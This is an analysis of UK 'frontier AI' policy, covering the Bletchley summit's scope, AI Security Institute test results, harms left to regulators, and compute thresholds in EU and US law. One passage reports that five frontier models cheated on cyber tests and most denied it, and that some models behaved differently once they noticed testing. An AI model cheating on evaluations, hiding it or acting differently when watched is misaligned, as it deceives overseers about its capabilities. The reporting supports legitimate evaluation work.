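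The thresholds also depended on tests that did not yet exist. Officials conceded that no set of tests was likely to detect every identified risk reliably, and suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings. They described capabilities as "the key driver of risk", whereas GO-Science put more weight on who uses a model and in what setting. Testing a model before release should reveal most of the risk if capabilities matter most, but if the setting matters as much, someone also has to monitor how people use the model, as regulators do under context-based regulation.

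### What the AI Security Institute later measured

The government's own testing programme dates from November 2023, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). For two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 models. Some date from 2023 or earlier, so the report's figures can be used to check the October papers.

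| Subject | Description in October 2023 | Early result from AISI | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Agents struggle with most tasks | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Cyber tasks for someone early in their career | Models give attackers limited help | Under 9% success, late 2023 | About 50% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | No system can replicate by itself, but agents can do some relevant tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
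| Solving problems in laboratory experiments | Models have some ability | First model to beat human experts, mid-2024 | Every frontier model tested beats them |

Officials described the models of 2023 fairly accurately and were right to expect fast progress. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months.

AISI's tests were more systematic than the examples in the discussion paper. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models exceeded the biology baseline by about 60%, which implies a score of roughly 61%. In another test, models wrote instructions for laboratory procedures. AI graders marked these out of ten, and a score below five meant that an essential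 step or component was missing. AISI then tested selected instructions in a laboratory to check the scoring.

AISI also ran the kind of comparison with ordinary internet use that officials had found missing in 2023. It asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% in the AI group. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, but AISI reported that novices with access to a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

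Some later evidence on societal harms was less alarming than readers of the 2023 paper might have expected. In AISI's experiments, people who researched political issues with AI were about as well informed afterwards as those who searched the internet, though other studies have found otherwise. On emotional reliance, the 2023 paper cited one chatbot user's remark, while AISI had a survey of 2,028 people. A third of them had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

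The UK government cautioned in its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use". Tests of separate steps can overstate how well a model would do on a whole task. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order. They were also still poor at simulated cyberattacks with several stages. Tests can also underestimate a model. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

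### Cyber tests in 2026

Models soon improved at multi-stage attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. AISI also reported that spring that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

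The AI Security Institute then built harder simulations. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because no route was planted, the result is harder to dismiss as skill at solving puzzles the examiners had set. The same month, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks they face.

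The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. That depends on how hard the safeguards are to bypass. By late 2025 AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

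Cheating is another reason for caution about scores. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that the institute checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Undetected cheating inflates a model's score, although finding a way to cheat can also take some skill. In GO-Science's "knife edge" scenario, evaluators similarly can't be sure that test results reflect how a model really behaves. In 2025, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of deliberate underperformance by models. It found none, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

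Results obtained without safeguards are most relevant to open-weight models, because users can remove those models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models from China, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, people may be able to download a model that can break into a network like Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027.

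## What the frontier category covered and what it left out

The government's later tests of AI's abilities in hacking and biology reflect the priorities that officials set for the Bletchley summit. Officials left many other problems with AI, including biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, to regulators and international bodies. This could be a sensible division of work if those bodies had the powers and staff to do their part.

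### The scope diagram

Officials included a diagram of the summit's scope in their discussion paper. It sorts AI systems into four groups by how general they are and how much harm they could do.

| | Less potential for harm | More potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Foundation models behind the frontier: out of scope | Frontier AI, such as the most advanced large language models: in scope |
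| Narrow | Low-risk narrow systems: out of scope | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering: in scope |

In the written description of the diagram, officials called the excluded narrow systems "low risk" but did not require the excluded foundation models to be low risk. This fits their belief that the most dangerous capabilities lay at the frontier. That belief was plausible for biological weapons in 2023, when even GPT-4 gave limited help, but much less so for fraud or discrimination, which don't require an especially capable model.

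The scope was also much narrower than the government's own idea of AI safety. In the summit introduction, the UK government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By that definition, a biased program that rejects a qualified job applicant is a safety problem. The AI Safety Institute adopted nearly the same definition and added social harms, according to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a discussion held by GovAI and the think tank Demos.

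One passage in the introduction makes the boundary less clear. Officials wrote that the summit should also consider the risks of frontier AI "in use cases", which they sometimes called narrow AI. But using a model for one purpose does not make it narrow. GPT-4 is still general-purpose when a legal research service is built on it. Read literally, the passage would let the summit discuss almost any product, which is hard to reconcile with the diagram.

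### Why misuse and loss of control came first

The UK government reasoned that a small set of harms was most likely to come from frontier AI or, in a few cases, from very specific narrow systems. It focused on misuse, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems, and on loss of control. Officials expected developers to soon release models many times more powerful, with abilities that even the developers might not foresee. By default, people who wished Britain harm could also obtain these models.

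The summit's organisers also wanted to avoid repeating other countries' work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process were already discussing other harms. The summit also could not cover everything in two days. Its first roundtable was about misuse of frontier AI, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the first day.

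The argument for starting at the frontier is stronger for loss of control than for misuse, because a system would need advanced abilities to evade its operators, while criminals can do a lot with ordinary models. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, concluded that the most immediate security risks came from making existing crimes easier and cheaper. People were already producing realistic images of child sexual abuse with legal software they could download and run offline. Officials gave DALL·E 3 as an example of narrow AI, so they would have classed many such image generators the same way. The committee also cited a report that users of the 4chan forum had taken only two weeks to turn Meta's leaked LLaMA model, which was well behind GPT-4, into chatbots that produced hate speech.

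The summit did not cover these abuses, but they were still regulated. When the committee asked about action on AI-generated abuse images, the government cited the Online Safety Act, a binding law, and its spending on policing and the National Crime Agency. It declined to say whether it was expanding this work.

### Where the other harms went

The government named misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider risks. It said existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best way to address them. In Britain, this meant the March 2023 white paper and "wider work across government".

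Very little of this had legal force at the time. The OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima code of conduct were voluntary, and the Council of Europe was still negotiating a treaty. The white paper's five principles were not in statute either, although each regulator could still enforce the laws it already had under context-based regulation.

| Left out or at the edge | Who was to handle it | Legal force in late 2023 |
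|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Existing regulators, guided by the fairness principle | None for the principle, but equality and data protection law were binding |
| Misinformation | International processes and work across government | The Online Safety Act for some content, otherwise little |
| Job losses | The white paper and work across government | No specific duties |
| Low-risk narrow systems | The regulator for each use | Any existing law on that use |
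| Models behind the frontier | Existing regulators, with central monitoring | No rules aimed at the models themselves |
| Firms and public bodies that deploy AI | Existing regulators and official guidance | Sector laws were binding, but most AI guidance was not |

The discussion paper has a section on each of the three harms that the introduction named. Officials wrote that bias could do particular damage in recruitment, lending and health care. They explained that deleting race and gender from the training data usually does not solve the problem, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details.

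They also called discrimination caused by a biased model "a kind of alignment problem", because the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The summit introduction similarly described loss of control as a risk from advanced systems that people would want to align with their "values and intentions". A biased model could therefore count as a mild case of a risk that the summit put first. The two subjects may well need some of the same research, but the government assigned them to different processes.

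In the discussion paper, officials treated deliberate disinformation as misuse and the accidental spread of falsehoods as a societal harm, but the same false article can be either, depending on who shares it and why. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation company Logically, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million. He estimated that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000. Writing false news articles in bulk doesn't require the best model on the market, so a government that tested only frontier models would miss much of this problem.

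Job losses were the worst fit for the process the government chose to handle them. None of the white paper's five principles is about employment, and the committee noted that skills were outside the paper's scope. Fixing this omission may not have been urgent, since the committee found no plausible evidence that AI was about to cause widespread unemployment. But it expected some workers to lose out and asked DSIT and the Department for Education to expand retraining.

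### Dangerous narrow AI

The summit's hosts included some narrow AI, such as bioengineering models, in its scope because they could not tell how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. They were also concerned that general-purpose AI might use narrow systems as tools. They did not say how dangerous a narrow system had to be to qualify.

The discussion paper left out even powerful narrow systems because of its "limited focus", and named the game-playing program AlphaGo, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3 as examples. This seems to have been a decision about what to cover in one paper, rather than a judgement that narrow AI was safe. The section on biological weapons still discussed AlphaFold2 and the protein-design tool RFDiffusion, because a frontier model can operate such tools and make them easier for people to use. It added that developers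 often release biological design tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. They thought that more targeted laws would suit such models better. They also thought that courts could more easily hold the developer liable, because someone who builds a model to find the most toxic chemicals or the most virulent pathogens intends the harm or can at least foresee it. They wrote that existing laws should already forbid making dangerous narrow models on purpose, and that where the laws were unclear, changing them would be "appropriate and urgent". They still counted a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to do severe harm in one narrow field.

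Their argument works well for a model built to do harm, but less well for one with a legitimate purpose, such as the drug-discovery system they used as an example of a chemical weapons risk. The developer of such a tool may have no harmful intent and little idea who will use it, so the developer's state of mind would not help a court much.

Rapid proliferation, one of the group's three reasons for regulating frontier models, is not unique to general-purpose AI either. Two of the group's five examples of proliferation involved narrow models. The chipmaker NVIDIA released StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic human faces, in February 2019, and within the year people had found its pictures on fake social media accounts. Other researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2 about two years after DeepMind announced it and released their version openly.

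The summit's approach is therefore the most sensible of these, as long as someone can test whether a narrow system is dangerous. Targeted laws could then apply to systems made to do harm, and government testers could examine legitimate tools that others might misuse.

### Older models and the organisations that use them

In July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from governance and attention, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His objection applies best to that month's dangerous-capability definition, which was meant for the next generation of models. But the relative-capability definition that the government took to the summit included the best existing models.

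People disagreed about whether even ChatGPT's models were frontier AI. British officials gave them as their first example of the term, but the Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research body, wrote in its recommendations for the summit that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, qualified. If specialists could disagree about the best-known AI product in the world, developers of less famous models could hardly be sure whether the term covered theirs.

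A more basic objection is that models behind the frontier can also cause harm. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on its capabilities, and that a model far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it affects. Seger proposed the term "commercial AI" for the smaller models behind the frontier that start-ups and other firms build on. She wrote that companies and public bodies were already using such systems to set insurance premiums, decide parole hearings, diagnose patients and watch crowds for criminal behaviour, and that cases of discrimination and breaches of privacy were rising. Her briefing was partly for GovAI, where Anderljung worked, so this concern was not limited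 to opponents of frontier regulation.

The category also directed attention to developers and away from deployers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), government departments and local councils were considering foundation models for making decisions, answering public enquiries and monitoring services. The institute recommended that public bodies compare a foundation model with older, better-tested tools that might do the job more cheaply or reliably before using it. A laboratory test for dangerous capabilities cannot show whether an older tool would be better. The institute considered existing guidance and impact assessments a baseline that might need strengthening. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, told the House of Lords inquiry that Canada had made ethics assessments compulsory for automated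 decisions.

Software can ruin lives without being advanced, or even being AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave the example of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon wrongly showed money missing from branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran the branches. The system did so much damage because the Post Office trusted its figures and had the power to act on them. A definition based on a model's capabilities leaves out both causes.

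### A biased recruitment tool and a biological threat

Two hypothetical cases show how responsibility was divided at the end of 2023. In the first, a British retailer ranks job applications with a program that a software firm built on a foundation model from 2021. The program gives lower scores to people whose names suggest they belong to an ethnic minority. In the second, an American company is about to release a leading general-purpose model that might help someone carry out a biological attack.

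The retailer is responsible for its hiring decisions. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers from discriminating, in many cases even unintentionally, and a rejected applicant can take the retailer to an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of applicants' personal data. The position of the software firm and the model's original developer is less clear, because the white paper had postponed decisions on liability along the supply chain.

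The applicants' main difficulty would be finding out what had happened. Officials acknowledged in the discussion paper that people may suspect a model has treated them unfairly but cannot see how it reached its result. A regulator with technical staff could investigate for them, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it had no specialists in AI governance and no data scientists. The Commission wanted to hire some but had little money to do so. The Information Commissioner's Office had nine people working on AI governance, and many more on related issues.

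The developer, which decides whether to release the new general-purpose model, would be mainly responsible for it. In a statement issued at the summit, the UK government called for tests before and after release, particularly for harmful capabilities that affect national security, public safety or society. Attempting a biological attack would be a serious crime, but no British law required the developer to check beforehand whether its model could help someone carry one out.

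The AI Safety Institute could examine the model if the developer gave it access. It had £100 million for its first two financial years but, as Seger pointed out, it was not a regulator, so it could not enforce safety standards or stop a release. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since written that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses any model as safe.

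The applicants were therefore protected by a strong law, but the regulator had no AI specialists. The government had money and specialists to address the biological threat but depended on the company's cooperation. The committee thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve", and recommended mandatory safety tests for models that are both high-risk and high-impact.

The committee had evidence that language models could already identify dangerous pathogens and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm, though an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. An attack could kill thousands of people, so even a small chance of one justifies a good deal of testing, and the government need not have spent that money on recruitment tools instead. But hiring a few data scientists for the equality regulator would have cost very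 little compared with the institute's budget.

If the software firm rebuilt its recruitment program on the newest general-purpose model, the government's testers might check that model for bias, because it is frontier AI. But they would not learn how the retailer had set up the program, what it asked the model to look for, or whether a manager reviewed the rankings. The Ada Lovelace Institute later found that laboratory tests of models are useful but incomplete, and recommended that regulators develop tests for particular settings, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Widening the frontier category to cover more models would not have solved this problem, because the harm depends on how the retailer uses the model.

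### Did the government's other work fill the gap?

Critics of the summit thought its scope drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Michael Birtwistle, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute article, told Tech Monitor that there was considerable evidence of such harm, from deepfakes to "discrimination in recruitment and public services". Davies and Birtwistle wanted a definition of safety that also covered accidents, poor working conditions in the AI supply chain, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing system from international governance.

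They welcomed the government's spending on research into frontier models. They thought that testing models before release and making developers more accountable would help with many kinds of risk, so they saw no need to design these measures for extreme risks alone.

The government replied that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of existing efforts. Its Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government's work remained balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, suggested in evidence published by Parliament that there might be a "false dichotomy" between regulation, safety and innovation. He accepted that the tone of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk.

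There is some evidence for the government's view. It was funding a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer, as well as university research and help for businesses adopting AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged in *Mission critical* (2023) that the agenda had broadened somewhat in the weeks before the summit, but still thought it dealt mainly with hypothetical extreme risks. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, told the Lords that the AI Safety Institute would examine societal harms and work with professional ethicists. The AI Safety Institute later studied emotional reliance on chatbots and their effect on political knowledge. But this research was about the public's use of chatbots and would not have helped the retailer's job applicants.

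The committee also found little sign that the other bodies were ready to do their part in a division of labour. Eight months after the white paper promised central teams to support regulators, a director at Ofcom, the communications regulator, was still unclear what "shape" this support would take. The government had also disbanded the AI Council in July 2023, and in September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on responsible uses of data and AI. Camrose told the committee that the government needed more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

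The frontier category probably did not cause most of these weaknesses, because the government had chosen its approach to regulation before it adopted the term. But the category made the imbalance worse by giving one set of risks a prominent name, a summit and a well-funded institution. The government listed the other harms in its own papers, but it was much slower to give anyone the means to deal with them.

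In February 2024 the committee praised the summit but concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". This only partly supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection, because the committee was at least as worried that Britain would miss commercial opportunities. It did ask the AI Safety Institute to develop ways of finding and reducing societal risks, and to take advice from ethicists and social scientists as well as security experts.

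Later assessments suggest that the gaps remained. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while the government was drafting legislation, supported relying on existing regulators but found that many lacked the money, powers and expertise to deal properly with bias, privacy and misinformation. It also suggested that frontier AI might need more central oversight alongside the work of existing regulators. In August 2025, almost two years after the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking who would decide what "safe AI" means and what powers regulators would have to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

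## From a policy category to legal duties

In 2023 British officials used the term "frontier AI" to choose guests for the Bletchley summit and models to test, but the term had no legal effect. The government argued in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation that the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need legal duties of their own, whatever their customers used the models for. The Labour Party promised such duties before it won the general election that July, but more than two years later Britain had no such law.

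### The exception to context-based regulation

In section 5.2 of the response, the UK Government said it still thought regulating uses was more effective than regulating technologies for the large majority of AI systems. It made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI systems" because existing regulators might miss some of their risks.

One reason was that a general-purpose model does not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, as the white paper had already conceded. Existing laws also tend to apply to whoever deploys an AI product, and that organisation may be unable to find or fix a fault in the underlying model.

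Officials illustrated this with an invented case similar to the retailer's recruitment program. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would normally be liable, as the last company in the chain. The supplier might also be liable, for example if it had acted as the firm's agent. It would be much harder to hold the foreign developer liable, even though the bias began with its model. Some British laws also apply only to organisations based in the country.

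The case shows a real gap, but a mediocre model trained on the same records would discriminate too. The case therefore supports duties for all developers of foundation models at least as well as it supports a special rule for the most capable models. Officials had a better reason for the narrower rule, which was that the most capable systems posed some of the greatest potential risk and were the least covered by existing regulation.

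The gap was also partial. Officials acknowledged in a footnote that the Information Commissioner's Office had enforced data protection law against organisations using AI, and that the medicines regulator could order unsafe medical devices off the market. Competition and consumer law applied to developers as well as deployers.

For the time being, the exception did not cover narrow AI. Officials thought an existing regulator was more likely to be able to handle a narrow system, though they might propose separate measures for dangerous ones. The Bletchley Declaration's definition of the frontier included some narrow AI, so officials had a smaller group of developers in mind than that definition would suggest.

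### What the duties might have been

The proposed duties would have made developers follow the white paper's principles, which until then had no statutory force. A developer might have had to disclose information about its training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance, or act against misuse and unfair bias. The summit had left bias, among other harms, to existing regulators, so such a law would have covered more kinds of harm than the summit did, though it would have applied to fewer models than the white paper.

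The government was in no hurry. It predicted that every country would eventually need legislation, but warned that binding rules could quickly become outdated or stifle innovation if they came too soon. It set several conditions for a new law:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
- Officials had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
- Ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
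- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- The new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Ministers would judge whether the conditions had been met, and none had a date or a measurable trigger. Parts of the response suggested that voluntary measures might not last. Officials wrote that companies' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems.

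In its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the government called the argument a "pro-innovation case" for binding requirements on a small number of organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had asked DSIT in 2023 to prepare for frontier regulation, welcomed the case for legislation but worried that the government's approach would cause unnecessary delay. It also said that if regulators could not reach the developers, smaller companies further down the supply chain might carry too much of the burden.

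### "Highly capable general-purpose AI"

The response quotes the white paper's definition of foundation models and the summit's definition of frontier AI, but uses neither term for the developers who might have new duties. It refers instead to "highly capable general-purpose AI", which is the first half of the summit's definition without the second half, the comparison with the best models of the day. Officials did not explain the omission. Without the comparison, the phrase does not specify how capable a system must be to qualify.

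The UK Government planned to settle this with "dynamic thresholds", which it could change as the technology advanced. Initially, officials would forecast a model's capabilities from its training compute, which the white paper had suggested monitoring, and its performance on tests in areas where high capability could mean high risk. They thought the combination predicted capabilities reasonably well, at least for the time being.

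They did not settle whether a model would have to meet both thresholds or only one, and asked for views on how to design such a "compound threshold". Requiring both would exempt small models with dangerous abilities, but if one were enough, officials might have to test models of every size to find those small ones.

California's legislators tried both designs in SB 1047, a bill the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, compares two versions of the bill in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have brought in more models as developers learned to do more with less compute. In the final version, a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations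 and cost more than $100 million to train.

The cost condition would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost nearly $100 million or more. If the price fell by 30% a year, the rate in the government's October 2023 discussion paper, a $100 million training run would cost about $34 million after three years, and the final version of SB 1047 would no longer have covered it.

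### Why a relative definition is hard to enforce

British officials could have avoided numerical thresholds by writing the summit's relative-capability definition into law, but it would have been hard to enforce. The Institute for Law & AI points out that when companies can't tell whether a rule covers them, some spend money complying unnecessarily and others are punished for breaking it by accident.

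Anderljung and colleagues had listed the requirements for a good legal definition in an appendix to their July 2023 paper. It should be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply, flexible enough to accommodate technical progress, and neither too broad nor too narrow. A relative definition is flexible because it moves with the best models, but it is imprecise and hard to apply.

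The appendix adds that a developer should know before training a model whether the rules will apply, since some duties may concern the training itself. It therefore suggests looking at the planned data, algorithms and compute instead of the finished model's abilities. Under a relative definition, the developer can't be sure in advance, because whether the model qualifies depends partly on what competitors release in the meantime.

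Some of the paper's authors nevertheless preferred a relative definition that would cover models trained with more compute than any already on the market. Officials would then not have to judge a model's dangers first. But a regulator would need to know how much compute every leading company had used, and a company would need to know the same about its rivals.

The appendix also considers applying the rules only to models likely to be more capable than the most capable model that tests have shown to be safe. One advantage is that the regulated group would shrink as regulators learned more. However, it is hard to predict whether a new model will be more capable. A model trained with less compute and data than a known safe model could still be more dangerous if it used a more efficient algorithm. The regulator would have to tell trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies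 may consider highly sensitive.

American chemicals law offers a way round part of this problem. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have already made in the country. Any substance not on the list counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. The Institute for Law & AI uses the Act as an example of an "epistemic" definition, one based on what regulators already know. A British regulator could similarly publish a list of the models it had examined, so that nobody would have to argue about what "today's" best models were. But developers often update their models, and someone would have to decide when an update counted as a new model.

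A definition based on dangerous capabilities would be tied more closely to the reason for having the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that an expert regulator could keep a list of sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but worried that the regulator would gradually add to it until the rules overburdened developers. Legislators could limit this by requiring the regulator to consider how large and how probable the harm would be, perhaps using a scale like the one in Britain's National Risk Register, the government's assessment of possible emergencies. Anderljung and colleagues expected such estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious, and considered none of their options fully satisfactory.

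### Compute, tested capability and company size

Compute has become the usual starting point because a company can estimate it before training begins and officials can check it afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues proposed exempting all models below a clear threshold, for example 10²⁶ operations, so that universities and small developers would not have to worry about the rules. A developer that can pay for enough compute to cross the threshold can probably also afford to comply.

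Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A single general threshold is particularly poor at identifying specialised dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor later revoked, set a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

Capability tests are a closer measure of what matters than compute thresholds. Better algorithms do not make them obsolete in the same way, because a model that achieves more with less compute also scores higher. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that good tests for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to design. Nobody can run the tests until the model exists, so they suit a duty to check a model before release better than a duty that applies during its development.

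Company size is the easiest of the three to verify, because revenue is in a company's accounts. A revenue threshold protects start-ups and universities, but it does not measure anything about the model. A company with hardly any sales can still do a very large training run if investors pay for it.

| Basis of the rule | Can a developer know before training? | Can officials check it easily? | What the rule is likely to miss |
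|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Yes, with access to records | Capable models that need little compute |
| Tested capability | No | No, they need good tests and access to the model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Company size | Yes | Yes | Dangerous models from small or new companies |
| Comparison with the best models | No | No, they also need data on competitors | Dangerous models behind the leaders |

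The laws now in force or about to take effect combine several of these. The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that threshold, and can add models below it based on their capabilities, number of users and other criteria. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

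California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while California generally allows 15 days.

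Numbers in a law need regular revision. In the 1990s American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls were ineffective at best for several years. The institute sees advantages in having legislators write a general definition and a regulator keep a more detailed one up to date. In Britain an Act could let ministers revise the figures through secondary legislation, which is quicker to change than the Act. This would be one way to implement the "dynamic thresholds" of the 2024 response.

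### Counting the operations

Engineers can estimate the compute needed to train a typical language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

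Training a model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. This is nine times the European threshold but 10% below the Californian one. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model, however large the developer's revenue.

The company would cross California's threshold if it used about 16.7 trillion tokens, or 11% more text. A developer close to the threshold could therefore avoid the rules by using slightly less data, probably without making its model much worse.

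Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters for each token, its training would take only 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

#### What the count misses

The total above covers only pre-training. If the company then used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁶. SB 53 counts this later training, so the model would become a frontier model in California partway through its development, though it would not qualify under a law with the same threshold that counted only pre-training.

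Neither California nor the EU counts the compute a model uses after deployment, although a model can often give better answers if it works on a question for longer. Their counts also do not reflect improvements from better scaffolding.

If a company openly released a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, another developer could also continue the training and pass 10²⁶ at a small fraction of the original cost. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested some minimal rules on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, which would be 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ operations if the threshold were 10²⁶.

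Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, causes a similar problem. Suppose the trillion-parameter model, using all its parameters, generates five trillion tokens of text, and its developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹², or 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below either threshold, although the small model may have learned many of the large one's abilities.

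The result depends on which operations the law counts. Generating the training text took about 10²⁵ operations, at two per parameter for each token. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes the generation of artificial training data in the total, which would bring the small model to 1.15 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold but still far below 10²⁶. Neither figure includes the 9 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model, without which the small one would be much worse.

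Progress in algorithms reduces the compute that every model needs for a given result. At the rate in the government's 2023 discussion paper, a halving each year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improved, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A falling threshold would track dangerous abilities better than a fixed one, but it would cover more developers every year, and British ministers had promised to regulate only a few.

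### "The most powerful" models

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech on 17 July, the monarch read out the new government's plans, which included seeking legislation to place requirements on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". But the government did not include an AI bill in the list of bills it published that day.

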